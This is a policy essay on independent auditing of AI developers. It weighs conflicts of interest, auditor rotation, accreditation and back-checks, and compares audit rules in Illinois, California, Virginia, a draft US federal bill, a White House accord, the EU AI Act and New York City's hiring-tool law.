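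Learning how a frontier AI company works takes longer than measuring a factory's smoke. Duflo and colleagues suggest that regulators should assign auditors for more than a year when the auditors must spend heavily to understand a client. For AI, a fixed three-year term might be reasonable. The developer would need a right to object to an auditor with a conflict of interest, such as a contract with a competitor, but the regulator should decide whether the objection is valid.

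Back-checks would work well for the voting claim because a stored chatbot answer stays the same, whereas a factory's emissions may change in the ten days between two visits. An opinion on whether a company has a sound safety culture would be much harder to back-check, because a second auditor could interview the same people and reasonably disagree.

The effect on behaviour might not carry over to AI companies at all. In Gujarat, the regulator threatened to close the factory or cut off its electricity in over 70 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit. If nobody can penalise a chatbot company for wrong voting instructions, a more truthful audit will inform election officials but may not improve the chatbot's answers.

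The AI market most like the one in Gujarat is probably the market for applications, not frontier models. Many companies run chatbots on licensed models, and an auditor can test these chatbots without seeing the models' weights. A regulator could randomly assign auditors to a few hundred of these companies and compare the audit results with those of companies that chose their own auditors. This would provide evidence about AI audits, which the Gujarat experiment cannot.

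The regulator should also look at prices. Before the reform, factories in Gujarat paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors could not have done all the measurements they reported. If a firm offers to test the voting claim for less than it would cost to collect and grade 3,000 answers, the regulator should ask what the firm plans to leave out.

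### X's change of auditor

The DSA limits some conflicts of interest. An auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, may not accept a fee that depends on the result, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. But the platform chooses the firm and can change it at any time.

The social network X refused to carry out FTI Consulting's recommendations after an audit covering the year to 23 August 2024 (*TIUC DSA Audit Report*, 2024). FTI's negative opinions on X's handling of systemic risks concerned subjects that the European Commission was already investigating. According to Albert, X cited the investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI.

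X's *2025 BDO Audit Implementation Report* (2025) names the accounting firm BDO as the auditor for the next period, from 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. BDO reached no conclusion on the obligations under investigation. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors.

Those facts are documented, but X's motive for changing auditors is not. Albert infers that X wanted "an auditor they could expect to withhold its opinions", but quotes no statement from X, FTI or BDO about the reason. The inference is plausible, because BDO belongs to the industry body that had recommended withholding conclusions in such cases, so X could have predicted what BDO would do. But FTI may not have wanted to continue, or BDO may have offered a lower price. BDO's decision to withhold conclusions is also weak evidence that it was favouring X, since EY and KPMG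 had done the same for other platforms.

Whatever the reason, other auditors saw a firm issue critical opinions and lose the client. That alone could make them more cautious.

When a US public company changes its auditor, it must announce within four business days whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and describe any recent disagreements about the accounts. The former auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's statement. If the DSA had a similar rule, readers would at least have both sides' explanations of why FTI left.

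### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the audited company. Insurers or business customers in high-risk sectors could pay, or the money could come from an industry-wide levy or a common fund run by a regulator. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of these yet because there is little evidence on how well they work. The Gujarat experiment is one of the few sources of such evidence.

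A levy would not have to be large. A levy of 0.01 per cent on a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would raise $1 million, which is the lowest estimate from Brundage and colleagues for an AAL-2 audit, the second of their four levels. But a levy removes the conflict only if someone other than the developer also chooses the auditor, because a company that selects its own auditor can still replace a critical one, even when a common fund pays.

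Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues call them natural clients for auditors. Two of the co-authors work for AIUC, which insures AI agents, so they have an interest in this solution. Relying on insurers also covers only harms that lead to claims. A voter who arrives too late to vote because of a chatbot's mistake will rarely sue anyone, so an insurer has little reason to pay for checking a chatbot's answers about voting.

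Publicly funded auditors do not need fees from the companies they audit, but they still depend on those companies for access to models. The UK AI Security Institute is government-funded but relies on companies' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. It therefore has to consider how its findings will affect its next request for access to a model.

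### Rotation, accreditation and liability

Rotation limits how much future income an auditor can expect from one client and brings in someone who has not already approved the company's methods. But a maximum term gives little protection if the company can end the contract early, as X's change of auditor after a single report shows. A fixed term that the company cannot shorten or renew would be better, because the auditor could not lose the work by being critical or extend it by being lenient.

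Accreditation is a formal judgment that an auditor is competent to do the work. It is central to the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which DSIT, the British government's technology department, published in September 2025. The roadmap considers three ways to improve the quality of AI auditors. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, summarises them in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025).

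The government could support professional certification or registration for individuals, but it thought a regulated professional body might be premature while AI was changing quickly. It could also have particular methods certified, such as a procedure for testing a model's performance, though the cost might exclude small firms. Or the national accreditation service could assess whole organisations for competence, consistency and impartiality, but few technical standards exist yet for such assessments.

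None of the three models changes who selects or pays the auditor. In Gujarat, the old system already included accreditation and rotation. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to audit. These rules did not prevent the false readings, probably because almost nobody checked the reports. Accreditation can show that an auditor is competent, but someone still has to check whether each audit was done properly.

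Britain has taken a first step towards making AI auditing a profession. In June, the government launched the consortium that the roadmap promised, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). BCS, the computing institute that leads the consortium, says in *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* that the group will write a skills framework and a code of ethics, and map the information that auditors need. Its initial term is one year. The code will be voluntary, so an auditor who wants to please a client can decline to adopt it.

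If election officials could sue an auditor for a negligent opinion they had relied on, auditors would have another reason to be careful. But they might also protect themselves by saying less, as Albert suspects some DSA auditors already do.

Auditors should be liable for careless work but not for every wrong opinion, because even a properly conducted test will occasionally pass a chatbot that doesn't meet the claim being audited. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice, which would be consistent with this rule. But a court could apply that protection only once the field had agreed on what good practice is.

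### Checking the auditors' work

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

A body that supervises auditors could recheck a sample of their work, as was done in Gujarat. Suppose an auditor grades 3,000 answers about voting and reports no errors, but has missed seven, enough to refute the company's claim. If the supervisor has independent election lawyers regrade a random 600 of the stored answers, it has about a 79 per cent chance of finding at least one of the seven (1 − 0.8⁷). The supervisor would also have to check how the auditor chose the questions, since regrading cannot show whether the auditor avoided difficult ones.

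The checkers must also be independent of the auditors. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that did the checks audited a different class of factory, so they did not compete with the auditors for work. Even so, Duflo and colleagues warn that the checkers might have begun to collude with the auditors if the experiment had lasted longer than two years. For AI, university departments could do the regrading, with a different department each year.

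The supervisor also needs protection from political pressure. The doubts about the PCAOB's latest results arose partly because the SEC could replace its board and cut its budget. An AI supervisor with a guaranteed levy and board members on staggered terms would be harder to weaken, although a legislature could still change the law.

### Too few qualified auditors

Most of these remedies assume that another qualified auditor is available. DSIT counted more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, worth about £1 billion in 2024, but said that independent third-party firms were a relatively small part of it. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The Chicago Tribune column *Illinois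 Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) argues that the profession described in the state's new audit law does not exist.

A shortage of auditors can strengthen their position. An auditor with many offers of work can risk losing a client, and a developer that needs an audit by law can't easily find a more lenient firm. But the shortage also makes strict independence rules harder to adopt, because they can keep qualified people from auditing. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. If 30 people a year joined a field of 300 from AI companies, and each had to wait two years before auditing, 60 people, a fifth of the field, would be waiting at any time. Many of them would be the people who best understood how the companies worked.

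A regulator may also hesitate to disqualify a bad auditor if nobody can replace it. Andersen's collapse reduced the number of giant accounting firms from five to four, and the survivors know that a government would be reluctant to lose another. The problem could be worse in AI, where only one organisation may have experience of a particular test. Developers can also avoid outside evaluations when evaluators are scarce, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires them only of developers who can find qualified evaluators.

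Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warn in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that ambitious methods may get lost among contracts and tight deadlines when large audit firms subcontract to specialists. Subcontracting can also hide a conflict of interest. Suppose an accounting firm with no ties to the chatbot company hires a testing laboratory that earns half its income from that company. The accounting firm's declaration of independence would be accurate but would not disclose the laboratory's conflict. The declaration should cover everyone who collects or grades the evidence.

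The shortage is worse for some audits than for others. Few people can look for hidden behaviour in a model's internal workings, so for that work a regulator may have to accept auditors with disclosed social or professional ties to the developers. Auditing the voting claim mainly requires statisticians, election lawyers and someone who can collect answers reliably. Plenty of these people work outside the AI industry, so a regulator could insist on assigned auditors, fixed terms and back-checks for such audits without waiting for a new profession to form.

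## What the new audit laws and agreements require

From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California has passed two laws about who may work as an AI auditor, and Virginia has ordered a study. Under a draft federal bill, licensed organisations would audit developers every six months. Six companies have also promised at the White House to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. These measures differ in whom they cover, what standard the audit applies, how often audits happen, what access the auditor gets, what the public sees and what follows a bad result. Most are about catastrophes, so they would do little about problems such as a chatbot giving voters the wrong deadline.

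### Illinois SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 in early July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues count Illinois as the third state to impose transparency and safety duties on large AI developers, after California and New York (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Those two states require developers only to describe how they use outside assessors. Cooley therefore sees the Illinois law as part of a shift from disclosure to verification (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

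The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to "large frontier developers", defined as companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law does not cover a company that runs a voting chatbot on another developer's model, regardless of how many voters use it.

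Auditors assess each company against Section 10 of the Act, which requires it to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The company chooses its own risk thresholds and tests, but the framework must describe how it sets the thresholds, tests its models against them, decides whether to release a model and protects the model's weights.

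Suppose a company promises in its framework to run 50 test prompts about biological weapons before each release. If staff run all 50 and follow the release rules, the company has kept its promise. But even a random sample of 50 prompts with no harmful answers would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 6 per cent. The auditor could criticise the test when assessing the company's internal controls, as the Act requires, but the Act sets no minimum standard that the test would fail.

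Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This gives the auditor a reason to compare the company's public statements with its internal evidence. The required audit doesn't directly cover the duties to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers, because those duties are in other sections.

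The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or tests of the model, so auditors may have to argue that they need them. Companies may make auditors read documents on site and restrict note-taking. These limits could conflict with the Act's requirement to follow generally accepted auditing standards, under which auditors document their evidence well enough for another auditor to review it.

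The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets and information that could harm security or public safety, but it must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. State officials also receive a redacted copy, so they may be unable to judge whether the redactions hide something important.

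An unfavourable report carries no automatic penalty, but the state attorney general can sue a company for breaking its own framework, making a banned statement or failing to have an audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately thorough (AAL-2) audit to cost $1 million or more, so a first fine for having no audit could cost less than the audit itself. A company that promises little in its framework also has less risk of being sued for breaking it.

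The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". It clearly excludes an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but it may not exclude a consulting firm that earns much of its income from the developer.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) expects few firms to qualify as auditors at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience. Companies have some time to find an auditor. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Since the Act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, the first public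 report may not appear until 2029.

### California SB 813 and AB 1405

California is setting rules for auditors before it requires anyone to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both bills on the same day, CIO Dive reports, and SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become an independent verification organisation (IVO). An IVO is a private body the state recognises as able to assess AI risks.

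The agency must consider an applicant's technical expertise, methods and independence. It must also set procedures for suspending auditors that break standards or have serious conflicts of interest, and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. IVOs may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess.

The law explicitly lets companies develop and run AI systems without an audit. A California State Senate press release calls it a voluntary framework. IVOs will report to the state every year on their own methods, funding and governance, but nobody has to publish audit results.

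If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the court may consider an audit that followed a recognised standard, but the audit does not settle the case. An early version of the bill would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care unless the person suing could prove otherwise, according to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Lawmakers were right to drop this presumption while nobody agrees on what a good AI audit is. A company whose chatbot gave dangerous medical advice could have defended itself with a certificate based mainly on cybersecurity tests.

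AB 1405 requires the agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the non-profit news organisation CalMatters. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct the audits the law covers, and members of the public can report them for misconduct.

SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. A journalist who asks a chatbot when the polls close isn't assessing any of these. If the registry uses the same definition, it should not stop journalists from testing chatbots.

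Illinois needs auditors a year before California's registry must open. A firm that gets California's designation in early 2028 might use it as evidence of the "demonstrated competence" that Illinois requires. The two states have no formal arrangement for this, but auditors will probably want a single qualification that several states accept.

### Virginia HB 797

Virginia's HB 797 only directs the legislature's technology commission to study how the state could license IVOs and to recommend legislation. It does not require audits or license anyone. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as planned. The coalition is an advocacy group that gave input on the Illinois and California measures, so it has an interest in presenting the three states' measures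 as a movement.

### The draft Great American AI Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft dated 2 June, prepared for Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would cover companies of the same size as the Illinois law does, but would require much more demanding audits.

Each company would have to hire a licensed IVO within a year of the law's enactment and undergo an audit every six months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, would issue the licences. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for their tests and for keeping those tests up to date. CAISI would have to revoke an IVO's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete.

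An IVO would check whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. In the example of the 50 prompts, an Illinois auditor would mainly check that the company ran them, while an IVO would also have to decide whether 50 were enough.

But the standard for "adequate" is difficult to apply. The draft requires enough protection to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. An IVO might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of helping somebody start an epidemic. Two competent IVOs could agree on every test result and still reach opposite conclusions, because test results cannot determine how much risk is worth taking. The draft allows CAISI to set minimum requirements for audits, which could reduce the disagreement.

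The draft is clearer about access, and would require companies to give IVOs timely access to unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems. Any restrictions would have to be narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO would have to describe any important limit in its report. Illinois requires auditors to describe what they reviewed, but they don't have to report that a company withheld something.

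The draft also covers models that change between audits. If the IVO concluded that a new capability or a change to the model had invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it would have to tell CAISI within seven days. The company would then have seven days to explain what it planned to do, along with the IVO's opinion on whether the plan was enough. This is close to the proposal by Brundage and colleagues that findings should lapse when important conditions change. It relies on the IVO noticing the change, which would be easier for the IVO than for an auditor who visits once a year, because the draft calls for ongoing verification.

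The public would see less than in Illinois. Individual reports would go to CAISI, which would publish periodic summaries of the combined findings. With so few companies covered, CAISI might have to keep the summaries vague to avoid revealing which company had a problem.

After an unfavourable audit, a company would have to tell CAISI what it planned to do and include the IVO's signed opinion on the plan. CAISI could order another audit or refer the case to the US attorney general. A company that broke its own framework could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, so a 30-day breach could cost up to $30 million, far more than the penalty for a first violation in Illinois.

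The framework rules and CAISI's powers would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. Because companies would have up to a year to hire an IVO, the system might run for only about two years before Congress had to decide whether it worked.

### Federal override of state law

One section of the draft covers the "federalization" of state laws that regulate the development of AI models. If Congress passed the draft, that section could displace the Illinois audit requirement. Other federal plans threaten state laws too. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot itself repeal them. The White House (2026) has also proposed a national policy framework for AI, which had not become law as of July.

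Illinois's law lets a company comply with federal rules instead if the state's emergency management agency recognises them as equivalent. Those rules must require independent audits and incident reporting at least about as strict as Illinois's. Latham & Watkins note that Trump signed an order in June setting up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. Neither that review nor the White House accord would meet the Illinois test, because companies could decline either one.

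### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and attempts to enter computer systems without permission.
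- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
- A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with the findings.

This arrangement resembles financial auditing, in which outside auditors also report to a committee of independent directors. But public companies must follow legal rules about their auditors, while the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summarizes its terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

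Desai criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. One might give a team deep access for months, while the other might hire the firm that designed its controls to examine only a few of those controls. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the assessors' work.

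Desai's firm sells such assessments and could gain business from stricter rules, but her criticism is right. The accord even allows an "auditor or evaluator", so a company could satisfy it with a technical test that isn't tied to any audit criterion.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. For now, the main pressure on a company to keep its promise is the embarrassment of breaking it. That pressure is weak if outsiders can't tell what kind of assessment took place.

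### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider must show that the system meets requirements such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Most providers are allowed to carry out this assessment themselves.

Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, are the main exception among the listed uses. Article 43 requires their providers to use an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless they have fully applied official EU standards or specifications. AI built into products such as medical devices follows the existing law for those products, which often requires a notified body too. A notified body can examine the provider's documentation and data and, where necessary, the model. If it refuses a certificate, the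 provider can't sell the system. Certificates last up to four or five years, but a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the rules on most listed uses. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these rules to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and the rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

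The list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. A chatbot that tells people how to register to vote would probably not qualify, because its purpose is to inform them. Even if it did, its maker could assess it without an outside auditor.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them for systemic risks. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026. The Act itself doesn't require developers to hire outside evaluators, but the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

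Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Its safety chapter requires independent outside evaluators to test a model unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable given the shortage of evaluators, but a developer could use it to avoid outside tests by offering terms that few evaluators would accept.

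### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City has required AI audits for longer than any other place. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use software to score or rank job applicants. They must have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

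The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, then compares the groups:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.80. This criterion is more precise than anything in the newer measures. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply.

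In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and his co-authors had 155 student investigators look for these publications at 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so under 5 per cent of the employers had published an audit. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to their tools. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output replaces human judgment or counts for more than any other factor, so an employer whose recruiters also read every application can conclude that it needs no audit.

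Enforcement has been weak as well. In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible city agency had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants rarely know which software rejected them. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one possible violation. The comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17.

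This evidence supports CDT's criticism that the law is too narrow. Another problem was that the city relied on complaints and missed most of the possible violations in its own checks. Illinois defines coverage by computing power and revenue, which leaves companies less room to interpret whether they need an audit. But it lets companies write much of the criterion they are audited against, so they still have discretion over what the auditor checks.

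### The measures compared

| Measure | Who is covered | Criterion | Frequency | Access | What the public sees | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | The Act's framework rules and the company's own framework | Yearly from 2028 | Necessary materials, including unredacted documents | Summary and redacted report | Possible fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
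| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors; no company needs an audit | State criteria for auditors, due by 2028 | No audit interval | No right of access | Criteria and, from 2029, a registry | Auditors can lose their designation |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody yet | Under study | None | None | No audit results | None |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Compliance, and whether protection is adequate | Every six months | Records, staff and systems | Combined findings | Response to CAISI, possible new audit or legal action |
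| White House accord | Six signatories | Whether internal controls work | No interval reported | No terms reported | No public report mentioned | Board committee oversees fixes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Some biometric systems and regulated products | The Act's requirements | Before sale and after major changes | Documents, data and sometimes the model | Basic registration details for many systems | No certificate, so no sale |
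| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most powerful models | Systemic risks | New models, with exceptions | Enough access for the evaluation | Summaries where needed | Developer must reduce unacceptable risks |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers using certain hiring tools | Impact ratios, with no pass mark | Yearly | Data on the tool's selections | Summary of results | No penalty for a poor ratio |

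### Which measures address generated answers

None of these measures requires an auditor to check the claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of a chatbot's voting answers are wrong.

The Illinois audit is mainly about safety procedures. An auditor may look at generated answers when checking a company's tests of whether its model helps with weapons, but only because the company promised those tests in its framework. Wrong polling hours are not a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, so even a frontier developer could get a favourable report while its chatbot misinformed thousands of voters. The accord also concentrates on controls. Its outside assessor might test answers to see whether a filter works, but none of the accord's reported terms require this.

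The draft federal law and the EU code come closer. An IVO would almost certainly need to see how a company's models respond to dangerous requests to judge whether its protections are adequate, and evaluators under the code test models directly. But the draft covers only catastrophic risks, and the code focuses on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. An evaluator looking for manipulation might study whether a model can change people's political views without asking it for a voter registration deadline.

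New York's law requires a number based on a system's output. The tools it covers give scores and recommendations, which an auditor can count much more easily than errors in free text. The EU's Digital Services Act covers risks to elections but sets no maximum failure rate.

Lawmakers have reasons to concentrate on procedures. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it remains very difficult to design tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A legal limit on wrong answers would also need a list of subjects, a definition of "wrong" and a way to sample private conversations. For catastrophic risks, counting failures would mean waiting for the harm the law is meant to prevent.

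California has the most freedom to address everyday errors. SB 813 isn't limited to catastrophes or to the largest developers, and it directs the state to consider whether auditors can assess a system "in operation". The working groups could therefore recommend a voluntary standard for measuring wrong answers about voting, with a minimum sample size and a rule for reporting uncertainty.

A modest extension of the Illinois law would help more with the voting claim. The auditor already checks compliance with the state's ban on misleading statements, and the state could extend that ban to any failure rate that a company advertises. Lawmakers then wouldn't have to choose an acceptable rate, because the company would already have stated one. But a company could avoid the audit by making no claim.
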